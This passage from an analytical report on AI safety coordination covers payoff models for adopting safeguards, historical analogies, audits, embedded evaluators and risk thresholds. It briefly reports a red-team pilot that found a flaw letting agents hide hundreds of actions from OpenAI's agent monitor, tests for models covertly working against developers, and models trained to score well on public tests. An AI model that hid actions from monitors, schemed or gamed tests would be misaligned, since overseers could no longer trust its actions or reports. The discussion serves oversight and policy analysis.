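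Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that this sort of monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines.

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to work on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". Lawfare quotes him as calling for both voluntary action and government action that binds everyone. But Karpf is right that a company can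 withdraw a voluntary example, and rivals deciding whether to follow must consider that.

When Amodei's first pacing essay appeared, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Anthropic was acting alone only in letting others inspect it, while slowing down depended on other companies. The six-week delay announced in November partly answers that criticism, but it was too recent at the time for anyone to know whether a rival would match it.

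### How soon rivals have to follow

The payoff model from the previous section can show when a developer gains by setting an example. Suppose the payoffs arrive each year, and one developer starts using the safeguard while its rival watches. If the safeguard costs 2, the leader loses 1 a year while it is alone and receives 7 a year once the rival follows. If neither used the safeguard, the leader would receive nothing.

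If the rival follows after t years, the leader's total over two years is

7(2 − t) − t = 14 − 8t

which is positive as long as t is below 1.75. The leader can therefore wait up to 21 months out of 24 and still come out ahead. It doesn't even need to be confident that the rival will follow. If a rival that follows at all would do so after six months, the leader ends up with 10 if it does and −2 if it never does, so leading is worthwhile at any probability above one in six.

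The next table repeats the calculation for other costs. The last column shows how much the rival gains each year by following the leader instead of continuing to skip the safeguard.

| Cost | Leader's yearly payoff alone | Leader's yearly payoff once followed | Longest wait that pays over two years | Rival's yearly gain from following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | No limit | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 1.88 years | 1.5 |
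| 2 | −1 | 7 | 1.75 years | 1 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 6.5 | 1.63 years | 0.5 |
| 6 | −5 | 3 | 0.75 years | −3 |

At a cost of 2, the leader gains 8 a year when the rival follows, but the rival gains only 1, so a small obstacle can stop it from following. Suppose installing the safeguard takes a one-off effort worth 1.5. The rival recovers this within the two years only if it starts in the first six months, and after that it has no reason to start. Good documentation and ready-made code reduce this effort, so a developer that wants rivals to follow its example has a selfish reason to publish its tools as well.

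Each developer would still prefer the other to go first. While the leader loses 1 a year, the rival gains 6 a year by being the only one to skip the safeguard. If the rival adopts the safeguard after six months, it ends the two years with 13.5 and the leader ends with 10. Both do far better than if neither had adopted it, but two developers that each hope the other will go first could wait a long time.

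If the safeguard costs 6, a leader that adopts it alone loses 5 a year. The leader would break even over two years if the rival followed within nine months. But the rival receives 6 by skipping the safeguard and 3 by following, so in a single round the leader's example alone fails, however clearly it shows that the safeguard works. The rival would follow only if disappointed recruits, customers or regulators lowered its payoff from skipping by more than 3. The leader could instead threaten to drop the safeguard unless the rival adopts it, but it would then be proposing a bargain rather than just setting an example.

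Amodei's account therefore makes most sense for moderately burdensome safeguards that rivals hesitate to adopt mainly because nobody else has. Publishing a framework is plausibly one of these, but a long delay in training may not be, because a rival that keeps training can take the lead.

The calculation assumes that the rival can see whether the leader is using the safeguard and believes the leader will keep using it. It also assumes, as before, that a developer gains less by being the only one to skip the safeguard than it loses by being the only one to use it. Otherwise, the rival may have no reason to follow, even at a cost of 2.

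### The three-point seat belt

Volvo's seat belt is a popular example of a company giving away a safety technology. In the late 1950s, few carmakers fitted belts, and the two-point belts available were neither very safe nor comfortable, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed a belt with three anchor points, which the company made standard in the front seats of two models in 1959. According to Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*, the company gave the patent to the world for free. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from a programme that honours inventors, suggests that it did so around 1963, when every Volvo had front belts.

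Volvo Cars' *debunking 7 myths around safety belts* claims that the belt could "very soon" be found in virtually every car worldwide. In the United States, a federal law helped by requiring carmakers, from 1 January 1968, to fit seat belts in all new vehicles except buses. In 1967, Bohlin had presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. This was Volvo's own research, but Lemelson-MIT says it helped inspire the American rule requiring three-point belts in the front seats of cars.

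In 1983, fifteen years after the rule requiring cars to be fitted with seat belts, only 14% of American vehicle occupants wore one. New York became the first state to require adults to wear a belt in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every state except New Hampshire had such a law. Belt use reached 66% in 1993, 82% in 2005 and 90% in 2016. Germans also took a long time to be convinced to buckle up every time, despite road-safety campaigns in the 1970s, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA).

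Laws probably account for much of the American increase in seat belt use, but not all of it. Police enforcement and publicity campaigns grew in the same decades. In New Hampshire, which still had no belt law for adults, about 70% of people wore belts in 2016. That was the lowest rate in the country, but five times the national rate in 1983. A habit can evidently spread widely without a legal requirement, though this one took three decades and neighbouring states' laws helped.

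The comparison with AI has an obvious weakness because drivers do not compete with one another. They left their belts off out of discomfort, habit or disbelief, not for fear of losing customers. The carmakers are closer to AI developers, but nobody can know how many of them would have fitted the belt without a law requiring it. The case does show that people can leave a free and very effective device unused even when it is already installed, just as a developer can install a monitoring tool and not read its alerts.

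The seat belt also shows how one company's example can spread through the law. Volvo fitted the belt early, so it had years of accident records, and these helped persuade regulators to require its competitors to fit the belt too. Amodei's hope that published risk analyses will improve public oversight depends on a similar mechanism.

### Nuclear locks and the know-how behind them

Countries have sometimes shared safety technology with their enemies. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this as a case of a leader sharing technology unilaterally out of self-interest.

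The payoff model helps explain why weapon locks were a good candidate for sharing. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons had locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have hit American cities. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. A state gives up little by fitting a lock that does not interfere with authorised launches, whatever its rival does. A developer gives up more when it adds a safeguard that makes its product slower than its competitors' products.

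A design does not always contain everything a rival needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared American attempts, including some that failed, to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both mattered. Sharing information about complex systems required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

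Engineers learn much of what they know by building and running systems, and they usually pass that knowledge on by working with someone. They can share a basic design in a document, but to get help with a complex system, the recipient may have to describe its own equipment, including the weaknesses it would least want a rival to know about.

AI developers face the same difficulty with some safeguards. A rival that wants a probe like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers has to build it for its own model. If its engineers got stuck, they could hardly ask Anthropic for detailed help without revealing how their model works. A toolkit such as Inspect, however, is general enough for a stranger to use from the documentation. If a company publishes both kinds of tool, the probe will probably spread more slowly.

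RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the locks. Contacts between experts can make cooperation possible later, so governments may need to start them before an emergency. A country that helps a rival make its AI safer also has to avoid making that AI more capable. RAND suggests it may be better to avoid technical matters and focus on subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. These are easier to share, but they would not help a developer that cannot solve the engineering problems.

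### Watermarks in image generators

Watermarking is the closest of these cases to AI safety tools. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked how many of 50 widely used image generators had adopted it before the European Union's marking rules took effect. They chose systems from top search results, Apple's App Store and the popular lists on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made at least two images with each system, one of "A PhD student" and one a fake photograph, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files with detection tools and read the documentation and any available code.

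The study found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Adoption varied greatly with the type of company.

| Type of image generator | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 8 of 10 |
| App connects to another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| App uses others' models under its own brand, without naming them | 3 of 15 |

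Many of the marks were also weak. Twelve systems put a note in the image's metadata, the descriptive text stored with the file. Anyone can remove this note, and social media sites often strip it out automatically. Eight systems used an invisible watermark in the image itself.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose image models many smaller companies use, put watermarks in some of their models with an open-source library. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that library's watermark in six systems whose providers had not mentioned it, but could not find it in many other systems that relied on the same two companies' models. Most of the smaller companies did not use the library, even though it was free and they had a working example to follow.

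Private benefits may explain the difference better than cost does. Many of the companies that marked their images also ran a search engine or a media platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that these companies wanted to keep unlabelled AI images off their platforms and out of their training data, since models trained on AI-generated material can get worse. In the model's terms, their b was larger. A small app gets little of that benefit, and its customers may prefer pictures that look real.

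Visible labels were rarer, appearing in nine systems (18%). Five of those let users remove the label, sometimes by paying for a subscription, so only 8% applied one that users could not remove. Adding a line of text to a picture costs almost nothing. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the low rate among the larger companies to the effect on users' experience, not to expense or technical difficulty, so a cheaper tool would not have raised it.

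The survey is a snapshot from early 2025, and its methods could have missed some private watermarks, so actual adoption may have been higher. As the first section described, several major providers added watermarks to text in 2026, when the European rules began to apply.

Watermarks also differ from most safeguards because their value depends on how many companies use them. A detected mark identifies a picture as machine-made even if only one company uses marks, but a missing mark means little until nearly every company does. Suppose half the pictures a newspaper receives are machine-made and nobody removes marks. If 38% of the machine-made pictures are marked, an unmarked picture still has about a 38% chance of being machine-made. If 95% are marked, the chance falls to about 5%.

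The first companies to adopt therefore contribute the least. Raising the share of marked pictures from zero to 10% reduces the newspaper's doubt about an unmarked picture from 50% to about 47%, while raising the share from 90% to 100% reduces that doubt from about 9% to zero. Early adopters still bear the burden of marking, and the last holdouts, whose adoption matters most, can attract the customers who want unmarked pictures.

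An agreement between a few companies could change this for images. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that almost all the apps that disclosed using someone else's model relied on Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If such suppliers built a robust watermark into their models, the apps' images would carry it unless the apps made the effort to remove it. At present, the apps have to add a watermark themselves. This change would not stop a determined forger with a modified copy of a model, but the suppliers would not have to persuade every small app to follow their example.

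## Assurance that rivals are paying for safety too

In the payoff model with a cost of 2, a developer uses the safeguard only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to use it too. Assurance is confidence in its rival's conduct that rests on evidence and would change if the conduct changed.

Rivals can check some safeguards from outside. A researcher can try to jailbreak a commercial model and count how often its filters fail, and anyone with the right detector can look for a watermark. Other safeguards leave no trace outsiders can find. For example, a developer may monitor the AI agents its engineers use, but only its staff know whether anyone reads the alerts.

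Publishing a safety tool does not let developers see how their rivals use it. Suppose a company announces that it audited its newest model with Petri and that the model scored well on honesty. A rival cannot tell whether the company ran every scenario or only the easy ones, whether it tested the version on sale or an earlier one, or whether anyone checked the transcripts. The rival also cannot tell whether a bad score would have delayed the launch, which is what it most needs to know, because delay is probably the most expensive part of taking an audit seriously.

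Even good evidence may not reassure developers if only one of them has it. An auditor might tell developer A in confidence that developer B uses a safeguard, which makes A willing to use it too. But B has heard nothing about A, and if B thinks A will probably skip the safeguard, B will stop using it. A can foresee this, so its confidence in B falls again. If the auditor publishes its findings on both developers, each knows them, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and creating it usually takes a public announcement.

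### How far a test result should raise confidence

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 40% likely to be using a safeguard properly. That is too low for the developer to use the safeguard itself at a cost of 2. The rival then reports passing a test it ran on itself. The test is easy enough that 80% of non-compliant developers would pass it, along with 95% of compliant ones.

Out of 100 rivals like this one, 40 would comply, and 38 of those would pass. The other 60 would not comply, but 48 of them would also pass. Of the 86 that pass, 38 comply, so a pass should raise the developer's confidence that its rival complies from 40% to 44%, which is still too low.

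Now suppose an independent auditor runs a stricter test, which 95% of compliant developers pass but only 20% of non-compliant ones do. This time 38 compliant and 12 non-compliant rivals pass, and the developer's confidence rises to 76%. In general, if a share q of non-compliant developers would pass, confidence after a pass is

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × q)

The next table uses this formula to show how hard a test must be to cheat before a pass is enough.

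| Situation | Confidence needed in each rival | Largest share of non-compliant developers that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, cost of 2 | 50% | 63% |
| One rival, cost of 2.5 | 75% | 21% |
| Five rivals, cost of 2 | 87% | 9% |

An audit can miss a fair number of violations and still be good enough when there is one rival and the safeguard costs little. With five rivals, the audit has to be very good. If all five passed the stricter test above, the chance that all five comply would be only 25%, assuming that they decide independently. A less expensive tool can also make an audit unnecessary. If the tool costs 1.5, a developer needs only 25% confidence in compliance, and it already had 40% before any audit.

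A failed self-test would be much more informative than a passed one, because it would lower the developer's confidence from 40% to 14%. But a company that fails can keep the result private.

### Coordination games in the laboratory

Economists have tested what people do when everyone gains from cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. The best-known experiment is in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, without talking to one another. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number.

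Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, so the players faced an assurance problem, not a prisoner's dilemma.

Choosing 7 over 1 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose 7. In a group of 16, if the other 15 decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to choose 7. The 50% figure matches the one in the payoff model at a cost of 2 only by coincidence.

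In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and 2% chose 1. But the lowest number in each of the seven groups was 4 or less, and players learned their group's lowest number after each round. By the fourth round, that number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth, 72% of players were choosing 1. Most of them had started out willing to make an effort and gave up after seeing that someone else had not.

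Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free for five rounds, and nearly everyone moved to 7. When the cost returned, the lowest number fell back to 1. By analogy, a tool that makes a safeguard free can be enough without any assurance about rivals, but a period of free use does not build trust that lasts once the safeguard has a cost. Group size also mattered a great deal. When the same two people played each other repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

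Communication helps players cooperate. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) studied pairs in which each player earned 1,000 points if both cooperated, nothing for cooperating alone, and 800 for the safe choice, whatever the other player did. Cooperating was therefore worthwhile only for a player at least 80% confident that the other would cooperate too. Without messages, pairs almost never cooperated. They did so about half the time when one player could first make a non-binding announcement of their choice, and about 90% of the time when both could.

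The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that such promises to cooperate prove little in many of these games, because a player wants the other to cooperate whatever the player privately intends. This also holds in the payoff model, where a developer that skips the safeguard gets 6 if its rival uses it and nothing otherwise. Students playing for small sums may not have thought of making a false promise, but a company with billions of dollars at stake probably would.

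Large groups can also cooperate if they start small and grow gradually. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with two players and slowly added others until there were 12. Some of these groups kept effort well above the minimum, while effort collapsed in groups that began with 12 players. Gradual growth worked only if the newcomers had seen the earlier rounds. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, let players leave advice for the next group. The advice worked best when everyone received it and the experimenters also read it aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard it.

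Unlike these students, AI companies know one another, talk, and can partly repair a bad choice later. The experiments still suggest that two or three developers could establish a costly safeguard more easily than the whole industry could, and that others could join after seeing it work. But the others would need to be able to observe the safeguard working. Players in the effort game saw only the lowest number, and a developer may likewise learn of a rival's neglect only after an accident.

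### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding evaluators at every frontier developer to give outsiders some of the knowledge that only staff have. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended during and after training. Amodei thinks these teams are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which the later steps of his plan would require.

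Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank supervisors. Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them.

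OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day, 12 September, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. By December, the two companies had quite different arrangements in place.

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information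 or the architecture of the models.

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's safety claims mainly through documents and conversations. For a 2025 review, it read an unredacted risk report and an unredacted internal critique of that report, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. The new team can look for things that nobody thought to put in a document.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots that limit whom the evaluators can talk to and exclude access to Slack, where much of the company's discussion takes place.

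| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or legal advice |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
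| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | One training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing made public about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### What the evaluators can confirm

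An evaluator with employee-like access could give rivals most of the information missing from a published test score. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could therefore find out whether staff ran an audit, on which model and with how much effort, and whether anyone considered delaying a launch because of the result.

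Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments of OpenAI under the November agreements checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first duty in Amodei's proposal. The assessments may still make OpenAI's models safer. Apollo, for instance, will test whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether models tried to do so during internal use. But a rival deciding whether to keep using a safeguard would learn little from the assessments about whether OpenAI is using it too.

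An earlier trial shows that even brief access can reveal a lot. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Rivals that read about the trial learned that OpenAI monitors its agents and that the monitoring had weaknesses, but they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the fixes.

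The number of evaluators also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects that a team with an employee's access will also have an employee's volume of documents to read, and will leave some of them unread. He adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

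The audit calculation gives some idea of how much this reduces confidence. The stricter test above caught 80% of non-compliant developers. Suppose the evaluators have time to examine only half of the places where a developer might not be complying, and catch 80% of the problems where they do look. They would then catch only 40% of non-compliant developers. A pass would raise a rival's confidence that the developer is complying from 40% to 51%, instead of to 76%. This is barely above the required 50%, though a non-compliant developer that did not know where the evaluators would look would still face a 40% chance of being caught.

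### Whom the evaluators answer to

Evaluators can publish their conclusions only on terms they have negotiated with the developer. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can remove only narrowly defined categories of information, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its permission to publish anything.

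OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In the summer trial, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

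Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but any remaining staff who share the two men's view may tell evaluators less, regardless of what the contracts allow.

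Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic raise a further doubt. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies also have a joint business group, formed under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

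METR is better placed because it relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on the companies' willingness to give it access. A team that publishes something very damaging may not be invited back, and nobody can require a developer to admit another team. In his November essay, Amodei proposes changing this by making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation.

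### What rivals learn

Embedded evaluators could know a lot about a developer without its rivals learning much of it. Companies fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to competitors, so the evaluators work under confidentiality restrictions. METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar precautions for evaluations of unreleased models. Only the researchers involved can see a model's output, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename. These restrictions make companies more willing to give evaluators access, but they also mean that OpenAI can learn from METR how Anthropic behaves only through what METR publishes.

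METR has also been reluctant to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with several developers, says that METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons of their capabilities or safety. METR also had a high bar for contesting redactions and let participants make a "silent exit". These choices helped it keep the companies' cooperation. But if a company can withdraw unnoticed, its absence from a report reveals nothing, and without comparisons a rival cannot judge whether others bear a similar burden.

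METR's report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of giving outsiders deep access. The project involved months of access to internal data, though Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. Nobody could have discovered this with a downloaded tool.

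However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish accepts that the removal makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

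He has a point. Another problem for assurance is that rivals learned from the report how fast Anthropic was moving, not how careful it was being. Learning that a competitor has doubled its pace could easily make a developer less willing to accept a delay. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, described earlier, information about ability can increase danger in this way.

Information about safety costs would be more useful and perhaps less sensitive. An evaluator could confirm, for example, that a developer screens every conversation, uses at least 10% of its computing power for safeguards, or held back a model for a month after a bad audit. A rival could compare these statements with its own practice without learning how the developer trains its models. Companies might still resist, since Anthropic considers information about computing power commercially sensitive, but a minimum reveals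 much less than an exact figure.

The evaluators would need to publish such statements about several developers at about the same time. If only Anthropic lets evaluators check its conduct, OpenAI may become more confident in Anthropic, but Anthropic will not become more confident in OpenAI. Both would know this, so they would lack common knowledge that both are complying.

### Open tests as instruments of an audit

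Publishing the tools that auditors use does help with assurance, because every developer can then see what an auditor measured and every auditor can measure the same thing. METR announced in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, and that the intended users included at least one government unit. A small evaluator can now begin work without building such a platform itself.

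A developer can test a rival's model once it is on sale. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. Each company got evidence about the other that did not depend on the other's own claims. But they relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, so the results do not show how well those safeguards work in the products. The tests also did not cover GPT-5, which was not yet available.

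*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies agree on how to run open tests and publish the results in a joint report that they all sign. The proposal cites Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers do not have to take part, but many do. A buyer can compare two cars because Euro NCAP crashed both in the same way.

How much a passed audit reassures a rival depends on who runs it as well as on the test itself. Suppose the software for the strict audit, which 20% of non-compliant developers pass, is public. If an outsider runs it once, a pass raises a rival's confidence that the developer is compliant from 40% to 76%. If the developer instead runs the same software privately up to five times and publishes only the best result, about 67% of non-compliant developers will eventually pass, assuming the runs are independent,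 and so will nearly all compliant developers. A published pass then raises the rival's confidence to just under 50%, which is too low at a cost of 2.

Tests also have limits that no auditor can remove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Developers can also train a model to do well on a public test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests, as a partial remedy, that companies give their internal tests to outside organisations that keep the questions private and distribute the results. Developers would then share the software for running tests, but not the questions.

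## Shared risk thresholds

A good audit can show what a rival's model is capable of, but not how the rival will respond. Suppose two developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and both models score 60 out of 100. If one developer adds safeguards at 50 and the other at 70, only the first will add them to its model. Even if both had chosen 50, one might hold its model back for months while the other added a filter and launched on schedule.

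A capability threshold is a decision about how to act on a measured score. Developers that want to rely on one another need to agree on the threshold and on what each must do when a model's score passes it.

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

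No test score settles whether a model has crossed either threshold. Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number. For new weapons, it compares what a team could do using the model with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. A rival that used the best models of 2026 as its baseline could test the same model and conclude that it adds very little.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers biological and chemical capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the framework has two levels, High and Critical, and that OpenAI must secure a model at the High level before deploying it. The framework applies the same levels to cybersecurity and to AI that improves itself.

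Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that a rewrite in February 2026 removed its references to cyber operations without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic no longer thought such operations likely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI said required stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic might well restrict an equally capable model under other policies, but the model would not cross any cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

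### Automated AI research

Both companies also worry about models that can do AI research, because such models could help build their successors faster than people can make them safe. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

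Developers would even need to agree on what it means to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A developer that doubled the nine instead would set the threshold at 18-fold.

Whether a threshold is crossed also depends on the baseline. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the speed of progress, but AI systems did enough research to restore the original speed. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without their research, but no faster than before. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that a case like this does not cross its threshold, because the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. A rival more worried about how much research people no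 longer do themselves could reasonably decide the opposite.

METR's November estimate, described in the previous section, leaves much to judgement even though the measurement was careful. Its plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the pace may or may not have doubled, and the speed alone does not show how much of the increase came from automation.

OpenAI has proposed a different measure for thresholds shared by all developers. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token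 a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16.

Two companies can get different perplexities from models that predict equally well. Suppose one model treats each word as a single token and gives the correct word a probability of 1/16, while another splits each word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. The companies could fix this by measuring per word or per letter. They would also have to use the same text and make sure neither model had seen it in training.

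InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures to encourage a common measure, but outsiders cannot verify them.

### Evidence and consequences

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once its models cross the threshold for automated research, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It recommends that every developer whose models cross this threshold also make a "strong argument" that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument would have to cover attackers backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic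 says it cannot promise to meet this standard on its own.

Rivals would find it hard to check one another's compliance with such a standard. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the evidence about a model and its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

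A developer that judges its own model has an incentive to conclude that the model is below a risk threshold. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

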